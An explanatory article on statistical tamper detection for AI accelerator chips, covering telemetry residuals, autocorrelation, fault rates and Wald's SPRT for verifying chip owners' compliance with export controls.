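# Sequential change detection for tamper evidence in AI chip telemetry

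## What a tamper monitor has to decide

Sequential change detection is the branch of statistics that uses a stream of noisy measurements to detect when the process behind them has changed. Factories use it to catch machines drifting out of adjustment, and nuclear plants have used it to look for missing material. A newer application, still mostly theoretical, is detecting tampering with AI accelerators, the specialised chips (mostly graphics processors, or GPUs) that train and run large AI models.

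The demand for chip telemetry comes from efforts to govern AI. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have evaded the restrictions on a large scale. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025. The Chip Security Act, which Congress was still considering in November 2026, would require a way to check where exported chips are. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes options ranging from facility inspections and company attestations to signals sent by the chip itself. Researchers have proposed more ambitious schemes, in which the hardware would report how much computation it has performed or which other chips it is connected to.

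All of these schemes share a weak point, because the chip sits in a building that belongs to the party under scrutiny, the chip owner. The party that wants assurance, perhaps a regulator or another state, is the verifier. (*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses "Prover" and "Verifier" for much the same pair.) Chip security has historically protected users from outsiders. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that here the users themselves could be the attackers, and they have physical access to the hardware. Commercial security features are not typically designed for a well-resourced attacker in that position, a gap that CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) identified early on.

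### Why settle for detection

O'Gara and colleagues distinguish several levels of protection. Tamper-proof hardware stops every relevant attacker, while tamper-resistant hardware makes attacks too expensive for some of them. Tamper-evident hardware lets an inspector tell quickly and cheaply that an attack has happened, but doesn't prevent it. Tamper-respondent hardware reacts to an attack, for instance by deleting its cryptographic keys.

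Tamper-proof chips would be preferable to tamper-evident ones, but they may not be achievable. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, judge that a nation-state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, although they find the cost per device hard to estimate. Enclosures are also harder to build for AI chips because they must keep probes out while releasing a lot of heat, up to 1,200 watts for an Nvidia B200. A tamper-evident design is likely to be quicker and simpler to develop, since it probably needs neither a battery nor a self-destruct mechanism.

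Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for confirming what an owner has done with its chips, provided that tampering with a large number of devices could not go unnoticed. An owner who fears discovery then has a reason not to tamper. A guarantee about future use would require hardware that disables itself, because an owner who no longer minds discovery can break the mechanism and keep using the chips, and the evidence would come too late to prevent it.

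Most of the tamper evidence in these proposals is physical, such as seals, cameras or a conductive mesh in the enclosure wall. Someone has to inspect a seal in person. Telemetry, meaning the measurements that a chip, its board or its host computer reports during operation, could cover the time between visits, and much of it already exists for maintenance. Telemetry is more ambiguous than a broken seal, because a chip that runs half a degree warm may have a foreign device on its board or dust in its heat sink.

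### What telemetry might reveal

In the experiments in *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026), software with ordinary user rights read 20 metrics from an Nvidia L40S GPU ten times a second, including temperature, power draw, clock frequencies, fan speed and memory error counts. Tampering could plausibly disturb several of these. A device spliced into a data path may add delay, and a disturbed cooling plate changes how the chip warms up under load. Sensors in an enclosure could add measurements of its capacitance and resistance, which an intrusion would alter. How large these effects are on a working accelerator is still an open empirical question, and the rest of the analysis depends on the answer.

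The chip's owner controls the host computer, and Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) observe in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that a privileged host can reset, forge or suppress the counters on today's GPUs. Statistical tests cannot correct forged readings, so a monitor needs at least some measurements to reach the verifier unaltered, for instance because a protected component takes and signs them. Petrie and Aarne favour several independent data sources, since an attacker would have to falsify all of them, and they single out power consumption as difficult to fake without physical modification.

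A verifier may also get only a handful of numbers per chip per day instead of a continuous feed. Cankaya and colleagues list GPU temperatures and fan speeds among the unverifiable data that an agreement might have to ration, because an owner could hide messages in them.

### What exists now

Monfared and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that current commercial GPUs lack tamper-evident or trustworthy mechanisms for monitoring their use, and that even the NVIDIA H100 has no built-in sealed logging. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service is a partial exception. A program on the host streams GPU telemetry to the cloud, and the service also performs attestation, a cryptographic check of the hardware's integrity against reference records. But NVIDIA announced the software as an opt-in service that customers install themselves. It helps owners look after their own fleets, but a verifier who distrusts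 the owner gains little from it because the owner may decline to run it. Such attestations can come from trusted execution environments, which are isolated zones on a processor. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that these environments still require research and development on AI accelerators before they are fit for governance.

The statistical side is even less developed. Monfared and colleagues measure how long a GPU takes to solve puzzles sent by a challenger. Some differences were very large, with responses on an H100 taking over 350 milliseconds longer when test data sat outside the GPU's own memory. However, the study sets no formal thresholds, reports no error rates, and leaves a theory of detection to future work. *ShadowScope* (2025) compares traces of GPU programs running normally with traces of the same programs under two known software attacks. On a similarity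 scale where anything below 0.1 counts as low, the averages for four benchmark programs lay between 0.018 and 0.088. Detecting differences this large hardly requires accumulating evidence over time, though detecting physical tampering by a careful owner might.

The two standard tools for accumulating evidence are CUSUM, a running sum that raises an alarm at a threshold, and the SPRT, which samples until the evidence favours one of two hypotheses strongly enough. Neither appears to have a published trial on tamper telemetry from AI accelerators, though the literature is scattered and one may exist. The closest work is *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (2026), which applies CUSUM to small hardware quirks in ships' radio transmitters to catch vessels that broadcast a false identity. Its guarantee on false alarms failed when the data came from different days, and the study had to work out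 how to restore it. Tamper monitors for chips could face the same problem, because they will have to run for years on a calibration done at the start.

### Residuals and errors

Raw telemetry mostly reflects what the chip is doing, so a monitor works with residuals. To compute a residual, it takes a measurement, subtracts the value predicted by a model of untampered behaviour (the baseline), and divides by the standard deviation of untampered readings around that prediction. An untampered chip's residuals therefore have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For example, if the baseline predicts 600 watts for a certain workload and room temperature, and the standard deviation is 8 watts, a reading of 612 watts gives a residual of 1.5.

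The shift, written δ, is the change that tampering causes in the mean residual. If tampering adds 8 watts on average, δ is 1. The residuals then scatter as widely as before, but around 1 instead of 0. About one tampered reading in six still falls below the old mean, and this overlap makes tampering hard to detect.

A false alarm is an alarm raised when nobody has tampered with the chip. A missed detection is tampering that triggers no alarm within the relevant period. For an accelerator, that period might be its working life, which O'Gara and colleagues assume is about three years. Detection delay is the number of observations between the change and the alarm. For a monitor that runs indefinitely, delay is usually more informative than missed detections, because almost any rule will eventually raise an alarm.

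False alarms have two sources. Random fluctuation causes chance alarms, which the designer can make as rare as desired by raising the threshold. The other source is innocent changes, which are real changes in the chip other than tampering, such as ageing, a fault or a firmware update. Raising the threshold only delays these alarms, because a failing fan, for example, shifts the temperature residual as persistently as tampering would.

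Innocent changes are also common. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or nearly nine times a day. Confirmed hardware issues caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. If even a few per cent of such faults shifted the residual, they would outnumber the chance alarms of any sensibly designed monitor. Other users' jobs can also change the readings. In *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller*, early recordings of a supposedly idle GPU showed 99% utilisation for this reason.

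So a monitor can detect only whether the mean has moved, and it takes an investigation to find out what the verifier wants to know, which is whether the owner moved it.

### Why single readings fail

The simplest monitor looks at each reading by itself and raises an alarm when the residual exceeds a fixed threshold. A fleet of 10,000 chips that each deliver one reading a day produces 3.65 million readings a year. With a false alarm probability of 1 in 3 million per reading, the verifier can expect roughly one false alarm a year across the fleet, which seems tolerable. If residuals are normally distributed and neighbouring readings are independent, this requires a threshold of 4.97 standard deviations.

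If an owner tampers with one chip so that its mean residual rises by one standard deviation and stays there, a reading must still land 3.97 standard deviations above the new mean to cross the threshold. Each daily reading has about a 1 in 28,000 chance of doing so, which makes the average wait about 76 years. Over a three-year working life, the monitor would have about a 4% chance of catching this chip.

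Lowering the threshold shortens the wait and floods the verifier with alarms:

| Threshold (standard deviations) | Chance alarms per year, 10,000 chips | Average wait for a lasting shift of δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 4,900 | 44 days |
| 4 | about 116 | 2 years |
| 4.97 | about 1.2 | 76 years |

None of these rows is attractive. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even rare false alerts become a real operational problem in a cluster of thousands of chips, and they are discussing enclosures whose response could interrupt a training run. Taking readings more often does not help by itself. At ten readings a second, a false-alarm probability of 1 in 3 million per reading produces a false alarm on each chip about every three and a half days, and readings a tenth of a second apart are far from independent. The calculation also assumes a normal distribution, which is optimistic because few data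 sets are large enough to show whether that assumption still holds five standard deviations from the mean.

The single-reading rule is adequate for large shifts. At the same strict threshold, it detects a shift of five standard deviations in about two days on average. It fails for small, lasting shifts because it ignores earlier readings. Averaging 25 readings reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.2, so a shift of 1 equals five standard deviations of the average. Twenty-five days of data therefore contain roughly enough evidence to detect a shift that the single-reading rule takes 76 years to detect.

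That comparison assumes the verifier knows on which day to start averaging, which it does not. The decision rule in Monfared and colleagues averages the response times of all completed rounds since monitoring began. This is reasonable for their purpose, which is to check that a GPU keeps up a minimum rate of work. As a tamper alarm, however, the rule would respond more slowly the longer monitoring had been running. After 1,000 clean readings, 25 readings with a shift of 1 raise the overall average by 0.024, less than the average's standard deviation of 0.031.

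### Three patterns of tampering

How much evidence builds up, and how fast, depends on the course the shift takes over time.

A lasting step is the case calculated above. The owner installs something, and the mean residual jumps from 0 to δ and stays there. This pattern is the easiest to analyse, and most textbook results assume it.

In a slow drift, the mean of the residuals moves gradually away from zero, because the owner proceeds in small stages or because the modification takes effect gradually. If the mean rises by a hundredth of a standard deviation per day, a plain sum of the residuals needs about 100 days to reach five times its own noise level, even when the starting day is known. By then the shift has reached a full standard deviation. Drift is also the pattern that most resembles ageing, and if the verifier keeps refitting the baseline to recent data, the drift will gradually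 become part of the baseline.

An intermittent change comes and goes, such as when an owner switches on a bypass only for certain jobs. If δ = 1 on one day in five, the average shift is 0.2, and detection takes about 625 readings instead of the 25 that suffice for a lasting step. Detection can be harder still if the owner knows when the readings will come and switches the bypass off for them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, disclaims any legal expertise but identifies the same weakness in that bill, under which audits must be "periodic" but need not be random. Monfared and colleagues send their memory challenges at random times for this reason.

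## Turning chip telemetry into usable residuals

The size of δ for a given signal depends on how far tampering moves the measurement and how much the measurement still varies after the baseline accounts for things like workload and temperature. The verifier also needs to know who could falsify the reading. The candidate signals differ considerably in these respects.

### Electrical measurements

An accelerator chip shares a circuit board with power regulators, connectors and smaller chips. Attackers usually prefer to target the board because the features they have to manipulate are a hundred to a million times larger there than on the chip. *SoK* (Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, 2025) reviews more than fifty board attacks and the methods proposed for detecting them.

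Attaching a probe adds capacitance to a circuit, which changes its impedance (its opposition to alternating current). Rerouting a signal through a foreign device lengthens its propagation delay, the time the signal takes to arrive. Other methods in the review measure reflections or resonant frequencies. Some methods need bench instruments and check a board only at a single moment, so a monitor would have to use methods with sensors built into the board. Temperature, manufacturing tolerances and instrument error also affect these measurements. An owner could swap the sensor for a circuit that replays old readings, unless the sensor signs each reading together with a fresh random number from the verifier.

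To judge such a method, a verifier needs to know how subtle an attack can be, how sensitive the method is and how uncertain the measurements are. Harrison and colleagues found that few papers measure the physical disturbance that a realistic attack causes, and they know of no comprehensive study of environmental or manufacturing uncertainty. Researchers typically report which test cases their method detected, and most use different ones. A method that caught five soldered-on probes out of five may still miss a sixth attached more carefully. Harrison and colleagues conclude that security assessments based on tamper detection are statistical problems, and they hope to see methods rated by how likely they are to detect a particular attack.

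They would turn to cryptography before detection, however, because encryption and authentication protect links between digital chips no matter how subtle the tap is. They would keep tamper detection for parts that cannot run cryptography, such as power regulators, and as a second line of defence. For an accelerator, this suggests concentrating telemetry on power delivery, cooling and any unencrypted links.

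### Power and emissions

A foreign device on the board draws power, and altered firmware may change a running chip's power draw and electromagnetic emissions. One proposal in the review uses emissions to track the order in which a processor executes instructions.

A small device is hard to detect because ordinary work changes power draw far more than the device would. In *On the Partitioning of GPU Power among Multi-Instances* (2025), an Nvidia A100 running a stress test drew up to 500 watts at high clock frequencies and only 100 to 200 watts at lower ones. If a good baseline reduces the unexplained scatter to 8 watts, as in the earlier example, a device that draws 2 watts gives δ = 0.25. It then takes 400 independent readings for that shift to equal five times the standard deviation of their average.

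A chip's power readings can depend on what it was doing just before, as well as on its current workload. *PACER* (2026) describes how a GPU's activity changes within microseconds while its power management reacts over longer intervals. This causes power peaks when an application switches rapidly between busy and quiet phases, so two readings taken under the same nominal workload can differ.

The owner can forge power readings that pass through the host. A meter outside the owner's control prevents this, but an owner who has added a 2-watt device can still hide its power draw by giving the chip slightly less work. Measuring emissions requires a dedicated sensor close to the board, and the owner could move or shield that sensor.

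### Response times

A verifier can also set the chip a task and time the answer. Monfared and colleagues built four kinds of challenge:

- A proof-of-work puzzle makes the GPU search for an input whose hash (a fixed-length digest of data) falls below a target. The hash function needs a lot of memory.
- A matrix puzzle works similarly but uses large matrix multiplications, which occupy the tensor cores, the units that do most of the arithmetic in AI models.
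- A delay puzzle is a long chain of squarings. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra parallel hardware cannot shorten the chain.
- For the memory test, the verifier fills part of the GPU's memory with random data. At a random later moment it asks for a hash that the GPU can compute quickly only if the data are still there.

The puzzles differ greatly in how much their solution times vary. On an Nvidia T4, 1,000 proof-of-work times followed an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. A 10% slowdown therefore gives δ = 0.1, and detecting it at five standard deviations requires averaging about 2,500 solutions. The delay puzzle's times varied far less. If their standard deviation were 1% of the mean, for example, the same slowdown would give δ = 10, and a single solution would reveal it.

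Other work on the GPU also slowed the answers. A language model that occupied 9 gigabytes of the T4's memory delayed the proof-of-work puzzle more than one that occupied 2 gigabytes. On an H100, models that use the tensor cores heavily slowed the matrix puzzle most. A model with 72 billion parameters left too little room for the memory test's 60 gigabytes of data, so some of it spilled into the host's memory and the response slowed. Monfared and colleagues want to detect this kind of activity, but for a tamper monitor it is mostly noise, and a device that adds microseconds to one link has a much smaller effect than any they measured. The three puzzles also run continuously, which draws power and slows real work, while the memory test does little of either but ties up the memory it checks.

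The averaging rule in Monfared and colleagues accepts a GPU if its average time, minus an allowance for network latency, does not exceed the longest permitted time. The rule has no margin for random variation. After 20 rounds, it rejects a compliant GPU 47% of the time if that GPU solves proof-of-work puzzles at exactly the minimum permitted rate.

In an appendix to the same paper, Monfared and colleagues derive a better test but do not apply it to their measurements. It uses the known distribution of a sum of exponential times to set the limit for a chosen false alarm probability. With 20 rounds and a probability of 5%, the limit on the average rises to 1.39 times the slowest permitted time. The drawback is that a GPU working at 71% of the minimum rate then passes about half the time.

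Response times are harder to forge than counters, since the verifier checks the answer and the owner cannot produce it before doing the work. But the owner can pass the puzzle to another GPU. Monfared and colleagues add a numerical fingerprint that identifies the GPU's model but not the individual device, and they accept outsourcing to another GPU of the same model. That is reasonable for measuring how much computing takes place, but detecting whether someone has opened a particular chip's enclosure requires response times from that chip.

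Numerical results can also serve as a signal. *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature* found in experiments that repeated runs of a model under fixed settings gave bit-identical results in nearly all cases. A single deviation is then strong evidence that something changed, so the verifier doesn't need to accumulate weak evidence. But updating software libraries or splitting a model across GPUs differently also changed the results, so the verifier would need a reliable record of the settings.

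### Error counts and failed attestations

A device spliced into a link may cause transmission errors, and one between a processor and its memory may cause memory errors. Altered firmware should fail attestation. Ageing and ordinary faults also raise the error counts, and attestation can also fail because the chip was updated before the reference records were, or because a connection timed out. There appear to be no published rates for these benign attestation failures.

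A host that suppresses error counters still cannot forge a signed attestation without the key, but it can withhold one, so the monitor should count missing attestations as well as failed ones. The signature can also be attacked. Monfared and colleagues note that the guarantees for Nvidia's confidential-computing mode exclude advanced physical attacks, and that other researchers have broken the mode at low cost. An owner who obtained a valid signing key would pass every check, leaving the failure count at zero.

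### Building the baseline

The verifier begins with a reference period when it has good reason to believe nobody has tampered with the chip, for example while the manufacturer still holds it. Harrison and colleagues point out that trustworthy references are often hard to obtain, because they require either detailed modelling of the system or a sample known to be clean.

A single clean sample cannot represent a whole fleet because performance varies between chips. *PRISM* (2025) reports that the time for the same matrix multiplication varied by 1.64% to 14.04% across more than 20,000 Nvidia GPUs in production clusters. Across a thousand repetitions of each test on one representative GPU, the time varied by 0.98% to 6.46%. Manufacturing is one cause of the differences between chips, since it leaves them with different achievable clock frequencies and leakage currents (*ClusterBench*, 2026).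 The differences also persisted across batch sizes in *GEM* (2026), which covers three accelerator platforms. The slowest and fastest devices stayed the same, although larger batches widened the gap between them.

A fleet-wide baseline would therefore trigger alarms on chips that haven't been tampered with. If a chip is 3% slower than average and its readings scatter by 1%, its standardized residuals have a mean of 3 from the first day. Collecting more data doesn't average out this offset, but fitting the baseline to that chip alone removes it.

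Next, the verifier models how the measurement depends on conditions. For power, a simple version is

predicted power = a + b × activity + c × room temperature + d × age,

with the first three coefficients fitted to the reference period. Activity could mean utilisation multiplied by clock frequency, and a real model would need more terms. The choice of inputs needs care, because an input that tampering can change will hide the tampering. If the model includes the chip's own temperature, it will attribute the extra leakage power of a badly reseated cooling plate to the heat and leave nothing in the residual. Room temperature is safer. Reported activity has a similar weakness, since the owner supplies it and could overstate it to account for a foreign device. The verifier can avoid relying on it by taking readings only during a standard task of its own choosing, provided nothing else runs at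 the same time.

Ageing is harder to model because a chip barely ages during a reference period of a few weeks. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 GPUs at ByteDance that silently returned wrong results. About 25% of these defects appeared in testing before deployment, but 40% appeared only around a year after deployment, and the error rate typically rose once errors had begun. The manufacturer's analysis suggested that sustained heavy computation gradually changes the circuits' electrical resistance. The coefficient for age therefore has to come from older chips that did similar work.

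The expected error rate can also fall. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) describes how Meta introduced AMD's MI350X accelerators alongside its Nvidia fleet. The rate of training failures fell to less than half its peak as engineers fixed new problems with memory, communication between chiplets and silent corruption. If a verifier had set its baseline near the peak, tampering could later have doubled the failure rate without exceeding that baseline.

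Comparing chips with their peers removes many of these shared changes. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) examines a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs in which 60 machines ran the same training job. It compares each faulty machine with the 59 healthy ones, using readings taken every 30 seconds. A hot day or a new driver affects all the machines, so its effect largely cancels out. Tampering would cancel out too if the owner modified every machine in the same way at the same time, so a peer comparison can supplement a chip's own baseline but shouldn't replace it.

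Subtracting the prediction and dividing by the standard deviation would complete the residual if successive readings were independent. (The baseline is itself an estimate, and its errors matter when setting the alarm threshold.)

### Removing autocorrelation

Neighbouring readings tend to be similar, a property called autocorrelation. A heat sink that is slightly too warm now will still be slightly too warm a second later, and a job that slows one response will probably slow the next. In the simplest model, each deviation from the baseline equals a fraction φ of the previous deviation plus independent noise. The fraction φ is also the correlation between neighbouring readings, known as the lag-one autocorrelation.

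To remove it, the monitor subtracts φ times the previous deviation from the current one and divides by the standard deviation of what remains. If the deviation at reading t is e(t) and its standard deviation is σ, the residual is

r(t) = [e(t) − φ × e(t − 1)] / [σ × √(1 − φ²)].

These residuals are independent, but a lasting shift is now smaller, because the previous deviation contains the shift too and the subtraction removes part of it. A shift of one standard deviation in the raw deviations becomes

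δ = √[(1 − φ) / (1 + φ)].

For φ = 0.5, δ is the square root of one third, or about 0.58. The evidence in each reading grows with the square of δ, so each reading carries a third of the information that an independent reading would. It therefore takes 75 readings to match the earlier 25, and 475 at φ = 0.9.

The subtraction doesn't lose this information because the raw readings never contained it: a second reading that mostly repeats the first adds little. A monitor that ignores the correlation overestimates its evidence. With φ = 0.5, the average of 25 raw readings has a standard deviation of 0.34, not the 0.2 expected for independent readings. A threshold intended to be five standard deviations out is therefore only about three out, and the false alarm probability for each average rises from about 1 in 3.5 million to about 1 in 670.

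An abrupt change shifts the residual at the first tampered reading more than later ones, because the previous deviation is still clean and subtracting it removes none of the shift. With φ = 0.5, the mean residual is 1.15 at that reading and 0.58 afterward. An owner who introduces the change gradually avoids this small jump.

Autocorrelation also limits how much information faster sampling adds. Suppose the correlation between temperature readings decays exponentially, falling to 37% after a minute. Sampling ten times a second produces 864,000 readings a day, which carry as much information about a lasting shift as 720 independent readings. Sampling once a minute produces 1,440, worth about 665 independent readings. The slower rate loses about 8% of the information but sends one six-hundredth of the data, which helps if an agreement limits how much data may leave the facility. Real telemetry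 also contains slower fluctuations, such as daily cycles in room temperature, that a model with a single φ will not remove. The verifier should therefore check the residuals from the reference period for remaining correlation at lags of hours and days.

### Counts need their own treatment

Standardising works badly for rare events. Suppose a chip reports one memory error every 100 days on average, so the expected count is 0.01 a day with a standard deviation of 0.1. On a day with one error, the standardised value is 9.9, which would be practically impossible for normally distributed readings but happens here on about one day in a hundred.

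The remedy is to calculate the evidence directly from a distribution that suits counts. The log-likelihood ratio is the logarithm of how much more probable an observation is under tampering than under no tampering. For independent events at a constant rate, the Poisson distribution applies. If the expected number per period is λ₀ without tampering and λ₁ with it, a period with x events contributes

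x × ln(λ₁ / λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀).

With λ₀ = 0.01 and λ₁ = 0.05 per day, a day without errors contributes −0.04 and a day with one error contributes 1.57, which offsets about 39 error-free days. Monfared and colleagues use the same distribution in their appendix for a test that counts how many puzzles a GPU solves in a fixed time.

An attestation either passes or fails, so a Bernoulli likelihood fits better. If the failure probability is p₀ without tampering and p₁ with it, a failure contributes ln(p₁ / p₀) and a pass contributes ln[(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]. With p₀ = 0.1% and p₁ = 1%, one failure offsets about 254 passes. These weights depend on a guess at how much tampering would raise the failure rate, and the verifier currently has little evidence for that guess.

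Hardware errors also tend to violate the independence assumption, because one fault can produce a burst of messages. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied two and a half years of errors on Delta, a University of Illinois supercomputer with 1,168 GPUs. They merged identical messages from the same GPU if these followed each other within five seconds. Without this step, a monitor would count one fault as hundreds of independent pieces of evidence. Merging has limits, since one memory error on Delta persisted for 17 days before anyone reset the GPU.

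Error rates also differ between chips. In the Lablup cluster, three of the 63 machines accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a machine from a training job. Exclusions are an imperfect measure of faults because they partly reflect the operators' judgement. Still, this concentration suggests that a fleet-wide λ₀ would be too low for the weakest machines and would produce repeated alarms on them.

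### How often innocent faults occur

Field studies give a rough idea of the innocent changes that residuals will contain. The last column of the table scales each count to a fleet of 10,000 chips running for a year, assuming the same rate applies.

| Study | Fleet and period | Events | Per 10,000 chips per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lablup | 504 GPUs, 55 days | 17 failures of all kinds | about 2,200 |
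| Cui and colleagues | 1,168 GPUs, two and a half years | one error on the links between GPUs every 6.9 hours | more than 10,000 |
| Lei and colleagues | 35 million GPU-hours | 18 incidents of silent data corruption | about 45 |

Most of these events would not resemble a lasting shift. A GPU that stops working is easy to notice, and on Delta about a third of the jobs that met a link error still finished successfully. Faults that slow a GPU without stopping it are more troublesome. Lablup's analysts counted 21 failures machine by machine, and four were slowdowns. That scales to about 530 slowdowns a year in a fleet of 10,000, though with only four events the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter of that to two and a half times as high. According to *GUARD*, the usual health checks often miss such slowdowns because they mainly test whether the hardware functions correctly. A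 monitor based on response times would raise alarms on them.

Silent data corruption, in which hardware returns a wrong result without reporting an error, matters for any monitor that checks the answers to its challenges. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traced the incidents in the table to 13 faulty GPUs at ByteDance. All the faults were permanent, but the errors appeared only some of the time and depended on the numbers involved. On one faulty GPU, only one of 50 identical training runs went visibly wrong. Among the defective GPUs the paper examined, the share of replays that reproduced the error ranged from 100% down to one in a hundred million. A wrong answer to a challenge is therefore not proof of cheating, and neither are repeated wrong answers from the same chip, since a permanent fault can cause them.

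Telemetry from one GPU in the Lablup cluster looked particularly like slow tampering. When a row of a GPU's memory becomes unreliable, the hardware replaces it with a spare and adds one to a counter. Over about 55 days, this GPU's count of rows replaced because of correctable errors rose slowly at first, then passed 200 within a week and reached 254. The GPU reported no failure code throughout, and Nvidia says operators can ignore correctable errors. The host eventually stopped recognising the GPU, and the operators replaced it.

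## How the SPRT and CUSUM accumulate evidence

Once the verifier has turned a chip's telemetry into residuals, it needs a rule for combining them. Summing them works badly because the sum of independent residuals tends to move further from zero the longer monitoring lasts. Its standard deviation is 10 after 100 clean readings and 100 after 10,000, so a fixed threshold that suits the first few months will be far too low later. The SPRT and CUSUM instead sum log-likelihood ratios, which also supplied the weights for error counts and attestations. This sum tends to fall before tampering and rise afterward.

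### The evidence in a single residual

Suppose the residuals are independent and normally distributed, and tampering moves their mean from 0 to δ without changing their scatter. The probability density of a residual x is then proportional to exp(−x²/2) on a clean chip and to exp(−(x − δ)²/2) on a tampered one. Dividing the tampered density by the clean one and taking the logarithm gives

log-likelihood ratio = x²/2 − (x − δ)²/2 = δx − δ²/2.

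For δ = 0.5, this is 0.5x − 0.125. A residual of 1.5, like the 612-watt reading in the earlier example, contributes 0.625 because that residual is about 1.9 times as probable on a tampered chip as on a clean one. A residual of 0.25 lies halfway between the two means and contributes nothing. Any lower residual is evidence that the chip is clean.

On a clean chip, x averages 0, so the log-likelihood ratio averages −δ²/2. On a tampered chip, x averages δ, so the ratio averages δ² − δ²/2 = +δ²/2. The ratio's standard deviation is δ in both cases.

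With δ = 0.5, each reading changes the sum by an average of −0.125 on a clean chip and +0.125 on a tampered one, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A single reading is poor evidence, because about 40% of the readings from a clean chip raise the sum. But after 100 readings, the sum averages −12.5 on a clean chip and +12.5 on a tampered one, with a standard deviation of only 5.

The quantity δ²/2 is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence an observation carries on average. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, report that for any pair of distributions, the log-likelihood ratio also has a negative mean before the change and a positive mean after it. The tests below therefore also work with Poisson weights for counts and Bernoulli weights for attestations.

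### Wald's test

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced the SPRT for choosing between two fixed hypotheses. Here they are that every reading in the test comes from a clean chip, or that every reading comes from a tampered one. The sum starts at zero, and the verifier adds the log-likelihood ratio of each new reading until the sum reaches one of two boundaries. If α is the permitted probability of a false alarm and β the permitted probability of a missed detection, Wald's boundaries are

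- upper: ln[(1 − β) / α], where the verifier concludes that someone has tampered with the chip;
- lower: ln[β / (1 − α)], where it concludes that nobody has.

With both error rates at 1%, the boundaries are +4.60 and −4.60, since ln 99 = 4.60.

*The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, explains in full why these boundaries work. Any sequence of readings that ends at the upper boundary is at least 99 times as probable on a tampered chip as on a clean one. If such sequences occur 99% of the time on tampered chips, they can occur at most 1% of the time on clean chips. The same reasoning applies in reverse at the lower boundary. The argument does not require a normal distribution, so the verifier can set the boundaries without simulating the test, as long as the likelihood ratios are right.

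The average length of the test comes from Wald's identity: the average value of the sum when the test stops equals the average number of readings times the average contribution per reading. On a tampered chip, the sum ends near the upper boundary with probability 1 − β and near the lower one with probability β, so

average number of readings ≈ {(1 − β) × ln[(1 − β) / α] + β × ln[β / (1 − α)]} / (δ²/2).

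For δ = 0.5 and error rates of 1%, the numerator is 0.99 × 4.60 − 0.01 × 4.60 = 4.50. Dividing by 0.125 gives an average of 36 readings. The test takes the same number on average for a clean chip, because the example is symmetrical.

A fixed-size test would average n readings and compare the average with 0.25, the midpoint between the two means, 0 and 0.5. For both error rates to be 1%, 0.25 must equal 2.33 standard deviations of the average. That standard deviation is 1/√n, so n = (2.33 / 0.25)² = 87. The SPRT needs fewer than half as many readings on average because it can stop early when the evidence is clear.

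The figure of 36 is slightly too low because it is calculated as if the sum lands exactly on a boundary, but the last reading usually carries it a little beyond. A standard correction for this overshoot raises the average to 38 or 39 readings and lowers both estimated error rates to about 0.75%. The length also varies a lot between tests, and about one test in twenty will last longer than 87 readings.

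### The optimality theorem and its conditions

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that any test, sequential or not, whose two error probabilities are no higher than those of a given SPRT needs at least as many readings on average, for both clean and tampered chips. *The sequential probability ratio test* calls this result unexpectedly strong, since one might expect a test could finish faster on tampered chips if it were allowed to take longer on clean ones.

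The theorem requires independent readings that all follow the same distribution, which is one reason for removing autocorrelation first. *Beyond boundaries*, a survey of Gary Lorden's work on sequential tests (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024), reports a weaker result for dependent readings. Under certain conditions, the SPRT's average length still approaches the best possible as the permitted error probabilities shrink towards zero.

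The theorem also requires the verifier to know both distributions, including δ. If tampering shifts the mean by 0.25 but the verifier has assumed 0.5, the sum drifts neither up nor down on average. The test then takes about 95 readings on average, longer than the fixed-size test, and is as likely to clear the chip as to flag it. Other tests keep the average length down for such in-between cases, but they need more readings on average when one of the two original hypotheses is true.

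A third limitation is that the SPRT compares only two hypotheses, while a verifier may want to distinguish a clean chip, a tampered chip and a chip with an innocent fault such as a failing fan. Finding the best test for three or more hypotheses is much harder. Bartroff and Tartakovsky describe a combination of SPRTs, one for each pair of hypotheses, that Lorden showed in 1977 to be nearly optimal when the error probabilities are small. The verifier would still have to know how a failing fan changes the residuals.

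Lorden showed in 1983 that a test that takes readings in at most three batches, instead of one at a time, can approach the SPRT's average number of readings as the permitted error probabilities become small. Two batches are enough in symmetrical cases like the example above. Batching could help where an agreement limits how often data may leave a facility.

### Why the SPRT cannot keep watch

The SPRT suits a chip that is already under suspicion, for example after another monitor has raised an alarm. The verifier then wants to conclude either that the chip was tampered with or that it wasn't, and the chip's condition presumably stays the same during the few weeks of the test.

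Open-ended monitoring is different because the chip usually starts out clean, and any tampering happens later. An SPRT started on the first day would probably clear the chip after five or six weeks of daily readings and then stop, so it would miss any tampering by the owner the following week.

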